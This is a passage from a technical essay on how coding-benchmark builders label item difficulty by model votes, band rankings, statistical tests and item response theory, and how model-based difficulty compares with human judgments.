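The easiest change is to run the voters twice, once for the labels and once for the scores, but this removes only the effect of luck. That is enough in the thought experiment, where a model's success on an item in the first run doesn't predict its success in the second, so every model scores 50% in every band. Suppose instead that each model always solves its own random half of the items and always fails the rest. The second run then repeats the first, and panel members again score 86% and 17%. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. At temperature 0, a second run would help very little.

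Leave-one-out labels deal with both luck and lasting quirks. To score a voter, the builder recomputes every label from the other voters' results and uses those labels for that model alone. This takes no extra runs. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score 17 models on easy, medium and hard questions, from a set of 10,198 practice questions for two finance qualifications. The same 17 models are the voters. Ten were reached through online services and seven were run by the team, and the two groups have equal weight in each question's average success rate. A question is easy if that average is at least two thirds and hard if it is at most one third.

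Lin and colleagues report that removing any one model leaves the difficulty scores almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.983, so this correction may seem unnecessary for such a large panel. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) likewise found that difficulties estimated from 12 models, on benchmarks including HumanEval and MBPP+, were stable when any one model was left out.

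That kind of stability is weak evidence, because the two sets of difficulty scores share nearly all their data. If 17 models solved questions purely by luck, the average of all 17 would still correlate at √(16/17) = 0.97 with the average of 16. In a 17-voter version of the thought experiment, with the cut-off for hard at one third, panel members would score 27% on the hard questions and an equally good outsider would score 50%. Stronger evidence is that separate halves of the finance panel agree closely about which questions are difficult. Lin and colleagues report a reliability of 0.902 after adjusting for the smaller size of each half, whereas pure luck would give about zero. Their labels therefore mostly reflect real differences between questions, and the bias from membership is probably modest. Since the correction needs only data the builder already has, there is little reason to skip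 it.

Leave-one-out labels are more awkward with a small panel, because a rule written for six voters has to be adapted to five, and no version matches the original exactly. In the thought experiment, the six-voter rule labels 11% of items easy. A five-voter rule labels 3% easy if all five must succeed, and 19% if at least four must.

The other drawback is that the models no longer face the same items in each band. In the CUDA results, leaving out GPT-5.4 creates an unsolved tier of more than 120 items, including all those that only GPT-5.4 could repair. Leaving out GLM-4.7 keeps the unsolved tier at 91 items, because GLM solved no item that every other voter failed. GPT-5.4's 25% to 27% and GLM's 0% both fairly describe how each model does on items that every other voter failed, but they aren't scores on the same set of items.

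Leaving out only the model being ranked still lets its relatives vote. A stricter version leaves out the model's whole family, which leaves few voters when the panel is small. *FullStack Bench* would have four left to label items for either of its DeepSeek models. Whether this is worth doing probably depends on the items. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) ran a comparable test on search systems, which stopped counting documents as relevant if only one family of systems had found them. Across six such tests per collection, ten pairs of systems swapped order on one collection, eight on another, one on a third and none on a fourth.

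The cleanest arrangement is a separate panel of voters that don't appear in the ranking, so all the ranked models have the same labels and the same items. The drawback is that the builder can't rank the voters, and people usually most want to see the strongest models ranked. Older voters, like those of Zhang and colleagues, avoid that conflict but label too many problems hard. Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring an adversarially built test's difficulty with the same models that helped to build it. They also suggest filtering with a varied group of models instead of one, which might spread the unfairness more evenly, though they didn't test it.

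A builder who wants to rank the voters can use leave-one-out labels and publish which voters solved which items, so that others can recompute the labels. The case for a separate panel is stronger when the votes are used to filter items. Leaving out each model in turn would then give every voter its own version of the benchmark, which is useful for checking the selection but a poor basis for a leaderboard. In the Taiwanese quiz, these versions ranged from 1,505 to 1,679 questions.

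## How rankings change from band to band

A ranking changes between bands when, for example, one model beats another on easy problems but loses to it on hard ones. The change may reflect a real difference in ability, such as one model making fewer mistakes on routine code and the other being better at difficult algorithms. It may also be luck, because scores on a band with few problems are imprecise. The labels can also cause a change, because some of the ranked models voted on them or because the labels don't track difficulty.

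### Band sizes can decide the winner

Suppose that two models get the scores below on the three bands of *FullStack Bench*.

| | Easy (1,466 items) | Medium (1,184) | Hard (724) | All items | Average of the three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 64.4% | 56.7% |
| Model B | 85% | 60% | 30% | 64.4% | 58.3% |

Model A solves about 73 more easy items than model B, a five-point lead, and B solves about 72 more hard items than A, a ten-point lead, so the two tie overall. B ranks higher if the three bands count equally, because each hard item then has about twice the weight of an easy one.

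A benchmark with a different mix of easy, medium and hard problems would also break the tie. In AutoCodeBench, 62% of the problems are hard. With the same band scores and that benchmark's band sizes, B would win 45.5% to 40.2%.

An overall score that weights every problem equally suits a user whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of problems. Weighting every band equally stops a large easy band from dominating the score, but makes the score depend on where the builder drew the boundaries between bands. Publishing each band's score and size lets readers apply their own weights.

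### What the 2024 benchmarks found

Most of the 27 models tested in *FullStack Bench* did about equally well on the easy items. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and Meta's CodeLlama family were weaker in every band. Gaps between the other models appeared on the medium items. On the hard items, closed models, which companies offer only as an online service, generally beat models that anyone can download.

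Most of the change between bands is a widening gap between closed and downloadable models, not a change in ranking. The top four models overall were all closed, with scores from 61.8% to 65.6%, while the best downloadable model scored 58.1%. Lower in the ranking, two Alibaba models may have swapped places. The closed Qwen-Max solved 55.2% of all items and the downloadable Qwen2.5-72B solved 56.9%, so their order reversed if Qwen-Max led on the hard items. The paper doesn't give numerical scores for each band, so readers can't check this. Two of the closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also voted on the labels, which distorts their band scores.

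Rankings can also change between bands because the bands contain different mixes of subjects. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 71.6% on basic programming, compared with 57.2% for GPT-4o, but only 50.0% on machine learning, compared with 63.8% for GPT-4o. If machine learning made up a larger share of the hard band than of the easy one, GPT-4o would do better relative to o1-preview in the hard band even if difficulty had no effect.

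Zhu and colleagues filtered easy items out of ten image benchmarks and published the rank changes. CogVLM-2, a model with 19 billion parameters, rose six places, and Cambrian-34B fell five. Cambrian-34B led CogVLM-2 by 73.3 to 69.9 on the original items but trailed it by 50.2 to 54.4 on the items that remained after filtering.

CogVLM-2's result may be partly due to a change in the mix of subjects, and not only to skill at difficult questions. The filtering also removed faulty questions and questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture, and the builders kept at most 1,200 items from each benchmark. Together these steps raised the share of questions about charts and infographics from 17% to 34%, leaving out the captioning tasks, which don't count towards the total. CogVLM-2 beat Cambrian-34B by 12 points on those chart and infographic questions.

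The published totals match an average that counts every remaining item equally, so the effect of the new mix of subjects can be estimated. Giving each subject its original weight would reduce CogVLM-2's lead on the filtered items from 4.3 points to about 1.7, so the new mix explains a good part of the reversal. The rest comes from which questions were kept within each subject, and the published figures don't separate the effect of removing easy questions from that of removing faulty ones.

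### How imprecise a band score is

A benchmark's items are a sample of the problems its builder could have chosen, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share p of n unrelated items, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score near 50% is 1.9 percentage points on the 724 hard items of *FullStack Bench* and 8.7 points on a band of 33 items. A common rule of thumb allows two standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of about 33% to 67% for a score of 50% on 33 items.

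The formula assumes that a model's success on one item is unrelated to its success on another. But in *FullStack Bench*, a model that solves the Chinese version of a problem will usually solve the English version too. If the hard band consists of 362 pairs of translations, the true standard error is between 1.9 points and 2.6 points, the value for 362 separate items.

### Current models on LeetCode's three levels

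*PerfArena* shows that the ordinary bands now do little to separate the leading models. It used LeetCode's labels, so none of the tested models voted on difficulty. Each model wrote 231 solutions per level, covering 33 problems in seven programming languages. The table shows the share of solutions that LeetCode accepted from seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
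| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99% | 94% | 73% |

Eleven of the 13 models scored 90% or more on every level, so small differences on the hard problems decide most of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on the easy and medium problems but came eighth on the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest score on the easy problems but tied for the highest on the hard ones.

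Sol's reversal almost certainly comes from noise in the easy band. Its 98% and GPT-5.4 mini's 99% differ by at most three solutions out of 231. Those 231 solutions also provide much less evidence than 231 independent results would, because each problem is attempted in seven languages and the verdicts usually match. Across the whole set, about 90% of model-problem pairs had the same verdict in every language. Failing a single problem in all seven languages would lower a model's score in the easy band by three percentage points.

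GPT-5.4 mini's fall from 99% to 73% is very unlikely to be luck. The drop is 26 points, and the standard error of its hard score is under eight points even if the 33 hard problems count as only 33 results. The hard band can still be used to identify a weak model, but it can't reliably rank the best eight, whose scores are within about five points of each other.

Other tasks separate these models much better. *PerfArena* also had the models write ten complete programs that do heavy computation, such as simulating the motion of planets. All of GPT-6 Astra's solutions were correct, but only 31.4% of GLM-5.3 Flash's were, although LeetCode had accepted 92% of its solutions to hard problems. LeetCode's hard problems were therefore not hard for GLM, and a ranking based on them would not have shown this weakness.

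### Tasks that are hard for only one of the leaders

Some differences between models are real but don't follow any shared order of difficulty. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes to large software projects. Engineers who knew the projects wrote the tasks and chose how to award partial credit. Each model had five scored attempts at nearly every task.

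Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to show which is better. But their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

Luck in individual attempts explains little of this. Opus's score on the same task typically varied by 13.6 points from attempt to attempt, and Astra's by 7.3. With five attempts each, the gap between their averages on a typical task has a standard error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. Correcting the correlation for this noise would raise it only to about 0.45.

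Task selection probably explains more of the disagreement. The builders chose tasks that were difficult for current models, which left out many that would have been easy for both leaders. Including those would have raised the correlation. The models also used different tools to read and edit files, which may account for part of the disagreement.

Still, no single ranking of tasks by difficulty can fit both models well. A vote between the two would tend to label the tasks they disagree on "medium", even though those tasks are easy for one model and hard for the other. Adding more voters gives a better estimate of how hard a task is for models on average, but the task can still be easier or harder than that for a particular model.

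The most extreme example is a task from Asynq, a program that manages queues of background jobs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sixth in the overall ranking, averaged 75.6% on the task, while Opus, ranked first, scored zero on all five attempts. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite this as an example of a strict rule that removes all credit when a change breaks a condition the project's maintainers would insist on.

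The leaders also swap places depending on how many attempts have to succeed. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. Difficulty labels will therefore depend on whether a builder requires a model to solve a task once or every time.

### Labels that don't predict scores

Comparing models between bands makes sense only if the hard band is harder. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found a benchmark whose labels failed this test. It has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and its labels come from a human count of reasoning steps, not from a vote. An easy question needs one step, a medium one needs several clauses or a calculation, and a hard one needs several documents or complex arithmetic.

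Scores fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. The table shows those three, the model with the largest rise, and the average.

| | Easy (160 items) | Medium (182) | Hard (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

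The average is practically the same in all three bands, but with only 64 hard questions, chance could hide a real difference. Based on how much the models' results varied from question to question, the standard error of the gap between the easy and hard averages is about 3.4 points, so a true drop of more than about seven points from easy to hard is unlikely.

The ranking changed a lot between the easy and hard questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second place to last, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from joint seventh to first. Someone who saw only the band scores might conclude that Llama was the best model for difficult regulatory work.

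Pall offers more ordinary explanations. The hard questions tend to be explicit about which rule replaced which, while many medium ones depend on a single qualifying phrase, so counting steps may miss what makes a question difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline seems to come from the scoring, which compared each answer with a reference text and could reject a correct answer in a different format. The model scored 76.1% overall with this method, but 94.8%, the highest of the 12, when another AI model judged most of the answers by their content.

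A builder can check any set of labels the same way, by seeing whether scores fall from easy to hard. If the labels are based on how many panel models solved each problem, the check needs models outside the panel, because the panel's own scores fall by construction. If outside models do no worse on the hard band, a reversal in rankings between bands may be real, but difficulty doesn't explain it.

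### Testing a claimed reversal

A claim that model A is better on easy problems and model B is better on hard ones needs evidence for both parts. If A is clearly ahead on easy problems and the two are about level on hard ones, the gap has narrowed but the ranking hasn't reversed.

The most useful comparison in each band is item by item, because both models faced the same items. The ones that both solve, or both fail, don't help to decide which model is better. What matters is b, the number that only A solves, and c, the number that only B solves. On n items, B's lead is (c − b) / n, and its standard error is

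√(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

In the example at the start, B led by ten points on 724 hard items. Suppose that B alone solved 132 of them and A alone solved 60. The lead would be more than five times its standard error of 1.9 points, so luck is a very poor explanation. Suppose instead that the hard band had only 33 items, of which B alone solved five and A alone solved two. B's lead would be nine points, almost the same, but two equally good models would split those seven items at least that unevenly 45% of the time.

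Vrdoljak and colleagues used two computer-based methods that also work with partial credit:

- **Resampling:** A program draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It works out the gap between the two models on that set and repeats the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results show how far the gap could plausibly move with other tasks.
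- **Sign flipping:** A program randomly swaps the two models' scores on some of the tasks, which is harmless if the models are equally good. After 20,000 rounds, the share of rounds with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A small p-value means that luck alone would rarely produce such a gap.

Opus led Astra by 3.6 points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to 9.7 and a p-value of 0.20, so the lead could easily be luck. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 17.2 points, with a plausible range of 11.8 to 22.1.

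Counting the tasks each model wins can give a different result from comparing average scores. Qwen 3.8 Max scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and lower on 32, but its average lead was only one point, with a range from −2.2 to 3.5, because DeepSeek won its tasks by larger margins. A benchmark builder should decide which measure to test before seeing the results.

Resampling has to keep related items together. When *PerfArena* compared the speed of the models' LeetCode solutions, resampling each problem in each language separately made 53 of the 78 pairs of models look different. Resampling each problem together with all its languages reduced that number to 42. Pall found a similar drop, from 36 to 29 of 66 pairs, after keeping together questions that came from the same or linked documents. For *FullStack Bench*, the Chinese and English versions of a problem should stay together.

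### Looking through many pairs

A large table of results will contain some reversals by chance. The 27 models in *FullStack Bench* form 351 pairs, which makes 1,053 comparisons across three bands. If all the models were equally good in every band, about 53 of these comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 79.4% on Pall's easy questions and 90.6% on the hard ones. On its own, this rise has a p-value of about 0.02. But it was the largest rise among 12 models, so the p-value should be corrected for 12 comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies it by 12, which gives about 0.25. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Llama really does better on those hard questions.

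Holm's method, which both *PerfArena* and Vrdoljak and colleagues used, gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. With m comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. With either method, the correction has to cover every comparison the researcher looked at, including the ones that turned out to be uninteresting.

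### A reversal on a hard coding benchmark

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models once on four coding benchmarks and found a reversal that shows why a statistical test isn't enough. The last column of the table covers the hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, a benchmark about using software libraries.

| Tasks failed | HumanEval (164) | MBPP (378) | LiveCodeBench (175) | BigCodeBench-Hard (148) |
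|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 11 | 54 | 109 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 32 | 100 | 101 |

Llama was far behind Claude on the first three benchmarks but had the fewest failures of all six models on the last. The paper also counts each model's failures on tasks that one, two or more of the six models failed, which allows a rough test of Llama's lead over Claude on that benchmark. Llama was the only model to solve eight of the tasks, and Claude was the only one to solve two. The counts imply that at least 18 tasks were solved by one of these two models but not the other. If there were exactly 18, Llama solved 13 of them and Claude solved 5. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. If there were more than 18, the evidence for Llama would be weaker still, because its lead would still be only eight tasks.

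Sharifloo and colleagues also read the tasks that Llama solved and other models failed. Llama had often followed the instructions literally, while stronger models made sensible assumptions that caused them to fail the tests. For example, one task asked for every address in a computer network. Llama included them all and passed, while Claude failed because it skipped two that programmers conventionally leave out.

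Following instructions literally is useful, and some users would prefer Llama's answer. But many of the benchmark's tasks had vague instructions and strict tests, so passing often depended on guessing what the tests expected. Adding more tasks of this kind could make Llama's lead statistically convincing without showing that Llama is better at difficult programming.

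## Replacing three bands with a difficulty scale, and what the scale measures

*FullStack Bench* labels a problem medium whether two or four of its six voting models solve it. A benchmark builder can distinguish these problems by placing each one on a numerical scale. The usual tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. On a coding benchmark, the test-takers are AI models.

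### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and assumes that

P(the model solves the item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The curve depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry method for pairwise comparisons, with an AI model and an item as the two opponents.

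| | Weak model (θ = −1) | Middling model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 2) | Expected solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item with b = −1 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 2.2 |
| Item with b = 0 | 27% | 50% | 88% | 1.7 |
| Item with b = 1 | 12% | 27% | 73% | 1.1 |
| Item with b = 3 | 2% | 5% | 27% | 0.3 |

The builder knows only which models solved which problems, so a program looks for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change how likely the results are, so the builder also has to choose a zero point, such as the average ability.

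If every model attempts every item equally often, the number of successes on an item is all we can learn from the results about its difficulty. It doesn't matter which models succeeded. Suppose that exactly one model in the table solves an item. The strong model is e^(2 − (−1)) = e³, or about 20, times as likely as the weak one to be that solver. This ratio is the same for easy and hard items because the item's difficulty cancels out. If the weak model is the only solver, the result is unusual, but the fact that it was the weak model is not evidence about the item's difficulty.

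### What the bands throw away

A solve vote therefore collects the number needed for a difficulty scale, and the builder loses information by reducing that number to one of three bands. The table shows the difficulties the Rasch model would assign if six voters, all with an ability of 0, each attempted every item once.

| Solvers | Estimated difficulty | *FullStack Bench* label |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | too low to measure | easy |
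| 5 | −1.61 | easy |
| 4 | −0.69 | medium |
| 3 | 0 | medium |
| 2 | 0.69 | medium |
| 1 | 1.61 | hard |
| 0 | too high to measure | medium by the written rule, probably meant as hard |

The three bands give the same label to items with two and four solvers, which are 1.4 units apart on the difficulty scale, but different labels to items with four and five solvers, which are 0.9 units apart. However, with only six attempts, the estimates have standard errors of 0.8 to 1.1 units, so the scale can't reliably separate neighbouring counts either. It becomes much more useful with more models or more attempts.

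The panel's range also limits the scale. If every voter solves an item, the results can't show how far it falls below the weakest voter's level. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, point out that an item provides the most information about a model that has a 50% chance of solving it. Their method assumes that the panel's abilities cover those of the models tested later. A panel from 2024 doesn't cover the abilities of the leading models of 2026.

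Within its range, the scale, unlike raw counts, can keep an item's difficulty the same when the panel of models changes. If six models of ability 2 replaced the six voters, an item with a difficulty of 0 would go from about three solvers to about five, and its label would change from medium to easy. Its difficulty would still be 0 if the builder kept the same zero point, for instance by having both panels attempt some of the same items. The scale can also handle incomplete results. If only strong models attempted one item and only weak models attempted another, equal success rates would not mean equal difficulty, and the Rasch model accounts for this difference in ability.

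### When one scale is not enough

The Rasch model assumes that a stronger AI model has a better chance on every item, which is false when different models are good at different items. If three voters are good at web development and three at numerical computing, a web problem and a numerical problem can each have three solvers and the same estimated difficulty, even though each is easy for three voters and hard for the other three. This happens with real software work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the two leading models' scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42.

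A faulty item can produce a similar pattern. If strong models make a sensible assumption that the tests reject, as with the network addresses that Claude left out, weak models may solve the item more often than strong ones.

More flexible versions of IRT allow for some of this. The two-parameter model adds a number for how sharply each item separates strong AI models from weak ones, and multidimensional models estimate several abilities for each AI model. But these versions require estimating many more numbers, and a small panel may not provide enough data.

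### Twelve models on HumanEval and MBPP+

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* applies the Rasch model to 25 benchmarks. Two of them are ordinary code-writing benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 378 problems. The researchers chose 12 models from all levels of a public ranking, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, and had each model attempt every problem four times.

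They argue that an item's failure rate is a poor measure of difficulty because it ignores how capable the failing models are. That is a good reason to use IRT when different models attempt different items, but here every model made four attempts at every problem, so the Rasch model must put the problems in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between them. The scale isn't quite continuous, because 48 attempts per problem can produce only 49 different success counts.

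| | HumanEval | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation after removing one model | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Lowest rank correlation after removing one model | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| Stronger model did worse on an item | 16.5% | 22.6% |
| Easier item had fewer successes from a model | 20.5% | 23.5% |

For the top two rows, the researchers refitted the difficulties with each model left out in turn, compared the results with those from the full set, and found that no single model determines the order of the problems.

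But each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models, so even if success were pure luck, an item's average over those 11 would correlate at about √(11/12) = 0.96 with its average over all 12. The lowest MBPP+ correlation is no higher than that. By a rough calculation that treats all 12 models as equally informative and equally similar to each other, the averages in the table would imply a correlation of only about 0.65 to 0.8 between the difficulties from two panels with no models in common. Removing one model also can't expose a weakness that all 12 share, or show whether the difficulties apply to much stronger models.

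The bottom two rows are inversion rates, which measure how often the results contradict the expected order. On HumanEval, the model with the higher overall score did worse in 16.5% of the item-by-item comparisons. The researchers accept rates up to 30%, so both benchmarks pass. By comparison, the rates for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, are 4.8% for models and 6.0% for items.

Some inversions will occur even if the Rasch model is exactly right. If two models have a 70% and an 80% chance of solving an item and each gets four attempts, the weaker one will solve it more often than the stronger one 22% of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation when a 1.7-billion-parameter model outscores a 397-billion-parameter one. A better test than a fixed limit would be to simulate results from the fitted model and check whether the real data contain more inversions than the simulated data.

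The researchers also tried the more flexible versions. The Rasch model scored better than the two-parameter model on both coding benchmarks under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The multidimensional fits failed because separate runs of the fitting program gave different answers. So these data don't support a more complicated scale, but they don't show that coding ability is a single quantity either.

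The scale shows gaps in difficulty that three bands would hide. HumanEval has no problems in one stretch covering about a sixth of its difficulty range, and its five largest gaps together cover 42%. A model that improved only at those levels could get almost the same score as before. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the researchers used the scale to select items spread more evenly over the range. The average rank correlation between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking from the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random selections of the same size reached 0.895.

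### One task, eighteen prompts

All these estimates treat an item as a fixed piece of text. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) separates the task from the prompt that describes it. It used GPT-4 to write 18 prompts for each task in HumanEval+ and ClassEval, with different wording and three levels of detail. The most detailed prompts come close to describing the solution step by step. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B, wrote code for every prompt, and *TaskEval* used IRT to estimate each task's difficulty, between 0 and 1, from their combined results.

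A single prompt can greatly affect how difficult a task appears. All five models wrote a correct function for building a database query from the benchmark's original prompt, so a solve vote would label the task easy. But its difficulty across the 18 prompts was 0.75. The original prompt included an example of the finished query, which the new prompts lacked.

The other task was to check whether a list is in ascending order, with a limit on repeated numbers. All five models failed with the original prompt, but the difficulty across the new prompts was only 0.17. Saying that no number may appear "more than twice" was clearer than the original rule against more than one duplicate.

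The true difficulty of the database task may not be 0.75. Without the example, a model may have to guess the exact format that the tests expect, which is a problem with the prompt and not with the programming. The average also depends on how many detailed and brief prompts the builder includes. The original prompt is the right one for predicting scores on a published benchmark, because the tested models will see it. Several prompts are better for finding out whether a model can handle a kind of programming task, and for catching items whose label is due to their wording. Using several prompts takes at least 90 runs per task with five models, instead of five runs.

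### Counting who failed as well as how many

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, use a different method to estimate difficulty and ability together. Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP) borrows the idea behind PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A question's difficulty comes from the models that fail it, and a model's competency comes from the questions it solves:

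- competency of a model ∝ the sum, over the questions it solved, of (difficulty / number of models that solved the question)
- difficulty of a question ∝ the sum, over the models that failed it, of (competency / number of questions the model failed)

The method first sets aside questions that every model or no model solved. Because the two definitions depend on each other, a program then starts with equal scores and updates them in turn until they stop changing. Adding a small constant amount to every score at each step guarantees that the scores converge to a single set of values.

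Unlike in the Rasch model, a question's difficulty depends on which models failed it. In one example, 15 models got a question wrong. GPT-4o, which rarely fails, accounted for 33% of the question's difficulty, while the seven weakest of the 15 together accounted for 19%.

Zhang and colleagues applied EIP to 30 models and 35,550 questions, none of them from a benchmark that asks for code. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy, with no model moving more than four places. Qwen2-0.5B, which answered 20.2% of the questions correctly, overtook DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30.5% correctly, because it solved more hard ones. This may reflect luck rather than skill, since more than 60% of the questions are multiple-choice and EIP gives the most credit for a lucky guess when strong models fail the question. Lucky guesses would be much less of a problem on a coding benchmark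 with thorough tests.

To check the difficulties, 20 people judged which of two questions was harder, for 70 pairs. EIP's ordering matched the majority's judgment on 90% of the pairs, a simple count of failures on 62.9%, and the Rasch model on 50%, no better than guessing. The last two figures are inconsistent, because with complete results the Rasch model and the failure count should order every pair the same way, apart from ties. Either the program had not finished fitting the Rasch model or the comparison handled ties differently, so the 50% is not good evidence against IRT. EIP's lead over the failure count, 63 pairs to 44, is too large to be luck, and the comparison is worth repeating on coding problems.

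When half of the models were removed at random, EIP's question difficulties had an average rank correlation of 0.938 with the originals. This is a tougher test than removing one model. Even if the results were pure luck, the correlation for plain success rates would be about 0.71.

### Whether people find the same problems hard

Agreement with human opinion is a strange way to validate a difficulty scale for AI models, unless difficulty for humans and difficulty for models are assumed to be the same. The evidence on whether they are the same varies widely.

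*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used IRT on results from thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of three sets of questions. It also took the majority view of five participants on which question in a pair was harder. The IRT order matched the majority view on 94% of pairs from GSM8K (school-level maths), 74% from ARC (school science) and 73% from Winogrande (common sense).

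Many participants said they had trouble ranking the science and common-sense questions, so some of the disagreement may come from unclear human opinions. The check also covers only perceived difficulty, not how often people answer correctly. It doesn't cover code, because the difficulties of the collection's Codeforces problems already come from human contestants.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They fitted the Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions, and compared the resulting difficulties with measures such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K. On MATH,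 the correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08.

This contradicts the 94% on GSM8K less directly than it seems to. School grade and answer length only roughly indicate what people find hard, and a long answer can be routine. Kordi and colleagues show convincingly that these indicators are bad substitutes for model results, but a comparison with people's actual success rates could look different.

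They also checked whether the scale applies to new models, which matters for any solve vote. They divided the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty and tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used to estimate difficulty. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. This is better evidence than any number of refits with one panel member removed.

*RIDE* (2025) compared difficulties estimated from 35 models with difficulty ratings for maths problems on a scale designed for human competitions. The rank correlation was 0.34. Kendall's correlation was 0.25, which means the two orderings agree on about 62% of pairs of problems if there are no ties. The models' plain error rates correlated similarly with the ratings, as expected under the Rasch model.

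For code, Tambon and colleagues also found that developers and models differ. On a six-point scale, developers rated the database task 3 and the sorting task 4, but the database task was far harder for the models.

### Human difficulty inside the models

AI models nevertheless seem to hold a lot of information about what people find difficult. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict a label from a model's internal activity. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.88 on American maths competitions and 0.81 on Codeforces, both labelled using human results. On GSM8K, labelled using other models' results, the best figure was 0.58.

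The human and model labels in that comparison covered different sets of problems, and difficulty might be harder to predict on GSM8K. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) answers much of this objection by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same internal activity, recorded before the model starts to answer. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

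The gap doesn't prove that human difficulty is more fundamental, because a score based on many people's results may be less noisy than one model's success rate and therefore easier to predict. Still, the gap could help explain why Ballon and colleagues found that o3's judgments of which algebra problem was harder agreed well with human labels but poorly with o3's own failures. When asked about difficulty, a model may mostly reproduce what people find difficult.

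Difficulty for models may also be becoming less similar to difficulty for people. When the researchers let GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, reason for longer, its success became harder to predict from its internal activity, and the difficulty that the probe predicted for it matched human difficulty less closely. Human labels are therefore probably a worse guide to the failures of current reasoning models than they were to those of older models.

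### Which difficulty suits which use

Difficulty for models is the better choice for comparing models and for choosing items to add to a benchmark. It shows which items separate the models and which ones they all solve, whatever people think of the problems. Once the panel's abilities are known, a builder can estimate a new problem's difficulty from the panel's attempts at it, without refitting the rest. But the results go out of date, as the Taiwanese quiz did in about six weeks, so the scale needs a date and a list of the models behind it.

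Difficulty for people is more useful for deciding what work to give a model. A manager who wants to know whether a model can handle a junior developer's tasks learns little from a label that means "two of six models from 2024 solved this". Human working times and contest ratings also change more slowly, so they are better for tracking progress over several years. Lugoloobi and Russell make a related case for using human labels in training. As one small model improved at mathematics, its internal activity predicted human difficulty more accurately and difficulty for other models less accurately, though again on different sets of problems.

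A builder who has both measures can make good use of reviewers' time by having them start with the items on which the measures disagree most. If developers find a problem simple but strong models keep failing it, the problem may have a faulty test or a confusing prompt, or it may expose a real weakness in the models.
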